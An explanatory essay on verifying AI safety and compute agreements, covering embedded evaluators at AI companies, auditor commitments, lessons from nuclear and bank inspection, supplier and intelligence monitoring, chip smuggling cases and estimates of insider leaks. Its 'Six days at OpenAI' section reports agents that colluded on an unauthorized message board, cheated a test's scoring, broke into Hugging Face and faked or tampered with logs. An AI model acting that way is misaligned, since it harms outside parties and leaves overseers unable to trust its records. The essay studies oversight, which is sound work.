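Amodei made his commitment on September 12, 2026. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

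Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, roughly four times the OPCW's budget.

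Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, although it says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked in a published letter for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on what it finds.

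Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude and help other companies adopt it. Accenture had made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). So Accenture earns money when businesses trust these models, and a damaging report could cost it sales as well as a client. This is the kind of tie the letter warned about, though it doesn't mean that Faculty's staff will hide anything.

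The six people at Anthropic come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organizations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

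The METR team has company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but it can't see customer data, legally privileged information, or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. For a similar reason, the team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

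Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove certain details, and the evaluators can object in public.
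- In the top tier, which so far contains only METR, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

In October Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage and gave those evaluators more limited access and publication rights. Accenture's staff therefore don't yet seem to have the access that the September announcement described.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

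Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that on October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and one source said its position had changed by October 8. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

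The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators. An engineer will be careful about what she tells an evaluator if a colleague is listening, so this could have much the same effect as the minders who sat in on interviews with Iraqi scientists. Another proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. That would reduce leaks, but each company would need its own team of specialists, and no evaluator could compare two companies side by side.

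METR published its own proposals on October 14, asking for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about what evaluators could not see or had to leave out. The agreement that Anthropic announced the next day grants at least part of this. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing what it covers, so readers would know that the evaluators thought something relevant was missing.

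By mid-October, OpenAI had not presented a plan of its own. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a US law on frontier AI with embedded evaluators as one of its five elements. Until such a law passes, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

### The White House accord's auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. On December 3, officials met with the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying each company had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. An independent committee of each company's board should aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance.

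The published accounts of the White House statement give deadlines but name no auditor for any of the six companies. The companies have until January 31 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so an auditor hired on time could start work a month before there are standards to audit against. By the end of December, the companies need only publish a "roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

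### Six days at OpenAI

METR had already investigated a serious incident from inside an AI company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. They were not paid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

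The agents were supposed to be working separately, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

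An outside tester could hardly have discovered this by questioning the finished model. The investigators needed records of what the agents had written and done, which were on OpenAI's computers. But about 7% of the transcripts they examined were fakes. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a log is accurate just because the company is honest, since the AI systems may have altered it. She needs a copy that the agents can't change, or a separate record such as network traffic.

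Six days was also too short to read everything on the message board carefully. If all three investigators had spent ten hours a day just reading, they would have had about nine seconds for each message or file. They would have had to read a sample or use software to find the important ones.

The evaluators also did not choose the period they studied. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. The copy of METR's text in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI has also described earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to its own infrastructure. A company with something to hide could define the period to exclude the worst week.

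OpenAI could redact the report too. The investigators opened it by stating that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions (reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). This statement is helpful, but it could not cover any file that OpenAI never showed the investigators.

METR wants such investigations to become normal. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply, ideally with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. No AI investigator yet has the power of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate a plane crash without an airline's invitation and can demand records.

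### Reviewing Anthropic's own account

METR's earlier work at Anthropic was more like checking a declaration. Anthropic wrote a report about the risks of its models, and METR assessed whether the evidence supported it.

To review a 2025 report on sabotage by AI systems, METR read an unredacted copy and an internal review by one of Anthropic's teams. It also got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. In 2026 it reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research. For that review, it used five passages missing from the public version, another internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

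METR (2026) later published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines discussed there. METR also published the original review, and each version has an appendix explaining how the two differ.

But much of the evidence came from Anthropic, which chose many of the documents and wrote the answers. After the 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many claims on trust and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the process. An embedded team can do better because it can search for documents that nobody offered. If an employee says a test took place in May, an evaluator can look for the results and the messages people sent at the time.

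### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They work for the government, though the plant has to give them an office. Federal rules entitle them to immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is very close to what Anthropic promises METR. The rules also forbid plant staff from warning one another that an inspector is coming.

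These rights don't guarantee that inspectors will notice a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known about signs of leaks and corrosion but hadn't recognized how important they were or fully passed them on.

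In 1987, the NRC learned from a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room, and it ordered the plant to shut down. The NRC already had inspectors based there, but resident inspectors don't watch every shift, and people behave better when an inspector is in the room. Night-shift workers see what happens when inspectors are absent, so an AI agreement would still need a whistleblower program even if it had evaluators in every company.

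The NRC has long limited an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years, partly to keep her from becoming too close to the people she inspects.

### Bank examiners and the problem of capture

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. For example, a bank does not choose its examiners, who can call on a regulator with legal power over the bank.

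Examiners working inside banks have missed major problems. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on a set of trades in 2012, when about 110 government examiners were working at the bank. The *New York Times* reported that regulators had placed none of them in the unit that made the trades. Similarly, an AI company could have many outside evaluators in its testing team and none in the group conducting a secret training run.

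Examiners sometimes do little with the information they have. Wells Fargo staff opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the bank's main regulators, admitted in a 2017 review that its examiners had known since 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives. It found no sign that the examiners had made the bank investigate properly.

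Regulators can also come to share the views of the bank they supervise, which is known as *capture*. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to them. One staff member told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

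These cases are weak evidence of how often examiners succeed, because problems they fix early rarely make the news. Broader evidence suggests that supervision reduces risk. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied what happened after a regional supervisor of US savings institutions moved its office to Dallas in 1983 and lost many of its staff. The number of examinations in the region fell, and the institutions there took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere.

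The evidence on familiarity is less encouraging. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply large companies. Auditors reported fewer violations in factories they had inspected before. They also reported fewer when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit. Better-trained and more experienced teams reported more violations. A factory audit is much shorter than a posting at a bank or an AI company, so working alongside staff for years could have a larger or smaller effect.

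Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested whether different incentives could make pollution auditors report more accurately in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For one common pollutant, these auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when the real figure was 59%. In the experiment, some plants were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and had some measurements repeated by other technicians. This made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

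Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture resembles the old system in Gujarat, since the company chose the evaluator and pays it. Anthropic also chose METR but does not pay it. A better design might keep evaluators at a company for a year or two, long enough to understand its systems, then rotate them and have a fresh team recheck part of their work.

### What a rival state would need

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs, and METR reports that Anthropic has complied. China would have little reason to rely on the report, because an American company chose an American organization, decided what the evaluators could see, and could have withdrawn the invitation if the visit went badly. The report would also cover only one company.

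A treaty could change who appoints the evaluators. China could pick a team from a list that both governments had approved, perhaps including people from neutral countries. Both sides could pay into a common fund that gives evaluators the same fee whatever they find. National law would have to guarantee access and private conversations with staff, so that a company couldn't end either because it disliked the questions.

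China would also need some control over redactions. A neutral referee could read each disputed passage and decide whether it bears on compliance, without disclosing it. The evaluators would also have to report facts that China could test in other ways. For example, they could report that a named data center ran no job larger than 10^25 operations between July and September, and give hashes of the scheduling records. Inspectors could then compare those records with power meter readings. This would be more useful than reporting that the company has a good safety culture, which is hard to check from Beijing.

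Some of the access that METR lacks would matter here. A common rule of thumb for a standard language model is that

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the tokens are the pieces of text used in training. A model with 3 × 10^11 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the limit. But a model's size may count as part of its architecture, which Anthropic keeps from METR. Evaluators could use the number of chips and the length of the run instead, as in the example of B's secret run, but they would lose a useful cross-check.

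The United States would be reluctant to let anyone chosen by China read internal messages at Anthropic, and China would be reluctant to give an American team the same access at Huawei. American and Soviet inspectors lived near each other's missile factories during the Cold War, but they mostly watched the gate. An embedded evaluator's access would be more like that of an inspector in the design office. Governments might accept a narrower arrangement in which evaluators can see schedules, chip allocations and test results, and question the staff who produced them, but cannot see code.

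Even that would leave out military and intelligence projects unless the treaty covered them explicitly. If B's government ran its secret training at an army site, evaluators at B's companies could see only indirect signs of it, such as engineers suddenly leaving for jobs they couldn't discuss or a large chip order going elsewhere.

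## Suppliers, partner institutions and intelligence services

Even if B keeps every evaluator away from a secret site, it still has to equip it. A hidden data center for 10,000 chips needs more than 1,000 servers, about 13 megawatts of power, cooling equipment and a building. Outsiders will sell, deliver or install much of this. They may never learn what the chips are for, but A can compare what they do know with B's declaration.

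Baker and colleagues treat information from data center suppliers as a supplement to their six verification layers, because B could find ways around it. But these workarounds often involve more people. For example, if B hid a data center underwater to avoid satellites, it might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centers, and that company's staff could tell A.

### What each institution might notice

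The duties in this table are those in US law. The other entries are inferences from what each institution does.

| Institution | What its staff might notice | Duty to report | Why they might stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and distributors | A huge order from a buyer with no data center; repair requests from an unexpected country | No general duty, though they may not sell chips they know a buyer will divert | Lost sales; fear of blame for earlier sales |
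| Cloud providers | One customer using thousands of chips for months | None specific to AI training, though the government proposed one in 2024 | Customer confidentiality; the provider may be part of the project |
| Power companies | A request for a large connection; demand that barely falls at night | To energy regulators, but not about what the power is for | State ownership; secrecy orders |
| Builders | Unusual cooling, heavy power lines, rooms missing from the public plans | Building permits, which needn't mention chips | Secrecy clauses; hopes of more work |
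| Banks | Large payments through new or unexplained companies | Yes, they must report suspicious transactions | Pressure from the government; loss of a client |
| Customs offices | The declared contents, sender and destination of a shipment | To their own government | Bribes, or orders to let it through |
| Universities | Specialists who stop publishing; an unfamiliar employer hiring many graduates | Large foreign gifts and contracts, but not secret research | Dependence on government grants |
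| Government AI institutes | Test results for unreleased models; gaps in what a company tells them | To their own government | They may work for the state under suspicion |

Payment records can reveal a buyer who is missing from the shipping papers. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* describes a US case in which a company allegedly sent more than 20 shipments to freight firms in Southeast Asia but was paid by companies in China and Hong Kong. One shipment, worth $28.4 million, was supposedly for a buyer in Singapore whom US officials couldn't find. In another case, according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*, the accused received $50 million in wire transfers from China, and the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and comparing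 their reports with customs data, but note that a state could pay through shell companies.

A cloud provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses without reading the customer's code. A US proposal of January 2024 would have required providers to check foreign customers' identities and report some of the large AI models those customers trained. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI provisions a year later.

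Any such duty needs a low threshold. If B divided its secret run equally among five providers, each would see about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the agreement's limit of 10^25, so none would have a violation to report. If providers had to report anything above 10^24, A could add up the five reports, and B would need at least 35 providers to avoid triggering any report. Splitting a run this way is slow, but Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at it.

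A halt in a university's publications on a subject can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

The main weakness of national reporting duties is that B's banks and power companies would report to B, so A would depend heavily on foreign suppliers. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could avoid customs checks by making its own chips, but its plants might still need machines or repairs from abroad. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only seller of the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips.

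A treaty could also give suppliers a simpler rule. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site, and mentions mandatory reporting as one way to find such chips. A distributor could then report an order of 100 H100s for an unmonitored address without having to guess what the customer intended.

### Servers that went through Singapore

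Investigators have used supplier records to look for chips that may have evaded US export controls, though nobody has yet used such records to enforce an AI treaty. In early 2025 an anonymous informant alerted police in Singapore to a suspicious trade in servers. The police made arrests on February 26 and charged three men with fraud the next day.

In *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2025), the minister says that two American companies, Dell and Super Micro, supplied the servers to firms in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. Customs documents and other papers may have given a false final destination. Shanmugam didn't know whether the servers had left Malaysia, because "we have no visibility beyond our borders." He had therefore asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

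Prosecutors later alleged that managers at Aperia, a group of companies, lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus by saying that one of the group's companies would use the servers itself, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. The newspaper reports that the group's former chief executive and its companies are contesting all the charges.

By November 2026, five people and six companies faced charges. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that two of the companies acquired 917 servers worth more than $100 million from Aperia in 41 transactions. The authorities don't claim that every server contained Nvidia chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so $100 million would buy about 3,200 of them, roughly a third of the number used in B's secret run.

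Published sales figures would not have led anyone to these servers. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or about $23 billion, but only 1% of Nvidia's chips were delivered there, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, since companies often pay for goods in one country and have them delivered in another. The 917 servers were worth less than 1% of the $23 billion. Police needed someone to tell them which companies to look at, and could then use the documents to build a case.

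Accounts of how the case began differ somewhat. The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* says it came to light after a US investigation into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through other countries. Shanmugam said that the tip hadn't come from any government and that the United States had made no request. News of the US investigation may have encouraged the informant to speak.

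### When the supplier is deceived

Suppliers can check on their customers. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) relays a report that Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that those customers still had the servers they had bought.

An American case suggests how smugglers could defeat such an audit. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, including a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the company then had servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The servers shipped in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone were allegedly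 worth at least $510 million, enough to buy about 16,000 H100s at the same price.

When the manufacturer carried out an audit that August, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers. They later prepared some of the same dummies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department, and security cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers and putting the stickers on the dummies.

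A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*. Super Micro is not a defendant.

An inspector could probably have exposed the dummies by choosing a few servers and asking to see them switched on. She could also have asked the local power company about the buyer. If all $2.5 billion had gone on H100s, it would have bought about 80,000 of them, which would have needed around 100 megawatts. An inspector has reason to doubt a company that claims to own that many chips but has never asked for a large power connection.

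If the allegations are true, senior people at the supplier helped deceive its compliance staff. A verifier shouldn't rely on one contact there, especially one whose pay depends on sales. It should hear separately from the people who approve orders, ship servers and handle repairs.

Even without such a conspiracy, a company may be slow to open its files. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained in November 2026 that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation. The company says it was responsive. A treaty could reduce such disputes by setting a deadline for producing records.

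### What intelligence services can add

If B's suppliers won't talk, A can still try to learn their secrets by spying. Baker and colleagues make national intelligence one of their six verification layers because it can work without B's cooperation.

Intelligence services can recruit human sources, including people who work for a secret project's suppliers. In the early 2000s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold nuclear technology, and the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner helped it make centrifuge parts at a factory in Malaysia. Tinner later said he had been informing the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In October 2003, American and British officials arranged for a ship bound for Libya to stop in Italy, where searchers found thousands of the parts. Libya was already in secret talks with both countries, and it gave up its nuclear program that December.

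Recruiting sources is much harder in China. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012.

A can also intercept communications. The firm that installs a secret project's transformers may be less careful on the phone than the project's managers. Even if A can't decipher a call, it may learn something from who calls whom. For example, if a chip engineer suddenly starts phoning a remote construction site, A could investigate that site.

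Cyber collection means breaking into computers to copy what is on them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, describe how the agency got into servers at Huawei's headquarters and monitored its executives' communications. If A could do the same to B's scheduling system, it might learn what job each chip was running, which an inspector standing beside the chips couldn't see. But the same access might also let A steal B's models, so B would not accept it as harmless verification. B can make break-ins harder by keeping the project on a network with no outside connection.

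Few countries can do all this well. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to catch China cheating, and on China to catch the United States, since each has a strong interest in doing so. This wouldn't help if the two agreed to cheat together, or if the only state able to catch a cheating country were its friend. The United States, for example, has avoided officially acknowledging Israel's nuclear weapons since 1969. Strong states also sometimes need help from smaller ones, because Malaysian customs officers may know more than the CIA about where a server went.

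Baker and colleagues note that the nuclear inspectors at the IAEA have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An international body could have its own spies instead, but states would then have one more intelligence service to worry about. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, sees national agencies and international bodies as complementary. National agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while an international body has the legitimacy to visit the site and confirm or disprove the charge.

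### Who found Natanz?

The IAEA began using intelligence more after it missed Iraq's secret nuclear program. A member state can now brief IAEA officials privately about a suspected site. The agency compares the information with the accused state's declarations, its own inspection results, satellite images and other reports. It can then request an explanation or a visit, without necessarily revealing who raised the suspicion.

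The International Atomic Energy Agency's most famous lead came publicly on August 14, 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site near the Iranian town of Natanz. The exiles described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research organization, published satellite images of the site and identified it as a uranium enrichment plant.

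Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, visited Iran in February 2003. Iran told the agency that it had installed more than 100 centrifuge casings in a pilot plant and planned over 50,000 centrifuges for the main one. It also argued that building the plant hadn't broken its safeguards agreement. Under the rules it then followed, it had to provide design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The violations became clearer as inspectors followed up. Iran admitted, for example, that it had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it.

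People still argue about who discovered Natanz. The exile group credits its own sources inside Iran. Jeffrey Lewis, an American nuclear weapons expert, has argued that US intelligence already knew about the plant and had told the IAEA. Some journalists have reported that Israel found it and gave the information to the exiles, who could publish it without exposing an Israeli source.

The answer affects how much evidence the IAEA had. If the exiles, Israel and the United States each found the plant independently, the IAEA had three separate reasons to believe it existed, but if Israel told the other two, the agency had only one. A verifier that can't ask where its information comes from may mistake one source for several.

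### The disclosure dilemma

Suppose A has recruited an official who attends B's planning meetings, and he reveals the address of a hidden data center. If A publishes his notes, B will look for the leak among the few people who attended. If A publishes only the accusation, other governments may not believe it, especially if they remember the false American claims about Iraq.

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to expose a violation but hold back to protect their sources and methods. This concern can delay a disclosure for years. American intelligence had been watching Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow for some time before President Obama announced its existence in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, probably because it had realized that others knew.

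States can have another reason to keep quiet about violations. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken the rules, because it shows how common cheating is and makes each case look more threatening. If A announced that B had carried out a secret training run, a third country might start one too.

Carnegie and Carson propose solving the disclosure dilemma by giving the intelligence to an international body that can analyze it and act on it without circulating it widely. They tested this with new data on nuclear proliferation and found that as the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

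The second finding is harder to interpret. The IAEA also gained stronger inspection rights and better ways to detect traces of nuclear material in the 1990s, and these could have discouraged secret facilities too. Also, researchers can count only the facilities that someone eventually found.

Individual cases suggest that states share more when they expect some protection. In February 1993 the United States let the IAEA show its governing board secret satellite photographs of North Korea behind closed doors. The board then supported the inspection that North Korea refused. By November 2011, more than ten states had given the IAEA information about Iran's suspected work on a bomb. The agency considered this information credible overall, partly because it fitted what inspectors had found and what Iran had told them.

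However, an accused state will struggle to answer evidence it can't see. Some states wouldn't let the IAEA show their documents to Iran, which dismissed many of the accusations as based on forgeries. ElBaradei complained in 2009 that these restrictions made it harder to discuss the matter with Iran. The restrictions would have been a serious problem for Iran if it had been innocent.

Protection also doesn't persuade a state to share information if it would rather act alone. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria that it believed was a secret reactor. The United States didn't brief the IAEA until the following April, and ElBaradei criticized both the bombing and the delay. When inspectors reached the site in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The IAEA took until May 2011 to conclude that the bombed building had very likely been a reactor.

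No organization can promise perfect secrecy, either. In November 2012, hackers published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA, which they had taken from one of its old servers. A leak of details about a human source in a Chinese or American AI project would be far more dangerous.

An AI verifier could reduce this risk by asking states for only the information it needs to start its own investigation. State A could supply the address of the hidden data center without saying how it got the address. The verifier could then ask local suppliers about large deliveries and request visits to several buildings in the area. If inspectors found 10,000 undeclared chips, nobody would need to see the original intelligence.

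This wouldn't work under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues if the hidden data center were Chinese, because the technical body would have to pass the tip to Beijing. A country such as France would probably prefer to tell only Washington.

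## How likely it is that an insider speaks

Whistleblower programs, interviews and most spying depend on someone inside B letting a secret out, on purpose or by accident. A large group can keep a secret, though many people assume a leak is bound to happen. For about 15 years, the Soviet Union hid the size of a biological weapons program with tens of thousands of staff.

### A simple model

Suppose *n* people know about B's secret training run, and each has a probability *p* of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. One person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one report is therefore

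1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 300 people know and each independently has a 0.5% chance of speaking in a given year, the chance that at least one speaks that year is about 78%. If only 30 carefully vetted people know and each has a 0.1% chance, it falls to about 3%. The individual chances are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure for AI staff.

Even a 78% chance of a report within a year may not be enough, because B's run lasts only 100 days. The chance that one of the 300 people reports it in that time is about 34%. A later report could still expose the violation, but B would already have the model.

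On the other hand, people who leave a secret project still know about it. If 45 of the 300 leave each year and B replaces them, 525 people will know after five years.

### Estimating *p* from exposed secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from real cases. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He used three secrets that insiders had exposed:

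- Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM program, which collected internet users' data.
- Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis.
- Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's crime laboratory, revealed that it was using unreliable forensic methods.

Grimes assumed that each secret had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backward to *p*.

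| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

With the lowest of these values, a moon landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within four years.

B's secret is much smaller than that. The next table shows the simple model's results for Grimes's highest and lowest estimates and for the two illustrative values.

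| Yearly *p* | 30 people know | 300 people know | 3,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (illustrative) | 14% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% (illustrative) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 0.7% | 7% | 52% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Grimes calculates that about 500 people could keep a secret for 25 years with only a 5% risk of exposure, if *p* is as low as in the PRISM case. His paper therefore suggests that an AI project could stay secret for decades, although journalists presented it as proof that big conspiracies get exposed. Ross (2022) similarly points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that such arguments can't rule out a small group that never needs new members.

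The real *p* could be much higher, though. Grimes counted too many people, including the NSA's entire staff, because he wanted to be generous to the conspirators. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, *p* would have been about 0.04%, a hundred times his estimate.

It could also be lower. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Suppose there are 100 secret projects with 300 people each, and ten of them come out after six years. Applying Grimes's method to only those ten would put *p* at about 0.04%, when the true figure would be about 0.006%. Grimes accepts that his sample may introduce this bias but thinks his high headcounts more than make up for it. It's hard to see how anyone could check this, since nobody can count the secrets that haven't come out.

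Hagen also disputes Grimes's assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company gave the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little changed until Snowden produced documents seven years later. Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors. This is mildly encouraging for a verifier, because some insiders spoke years before the date Grimes used. A verifier that was listening might have heard them, though it would still have had to decide whether to believe them.

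The 2016 paper also has a mathematical flaw. In some of its graphs, the chance that a secret has come out falls as the people who know it die, although a secret that is already out can't become secret again. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) avoids this by adding up the risk over time. But it takes *p* from the 2016 paper, so it provides no new evidence about how often people talk.

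### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then built a huge program that violated it. In 1973 and 1974, its leaders set up an organization, later called Biopreparat, that hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and the Defense Ministry's own sites another 15,000. Other estimates put Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites.

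Other countries had some clues. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. Davis recalls that, despite the outbreak, a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons nebulous.

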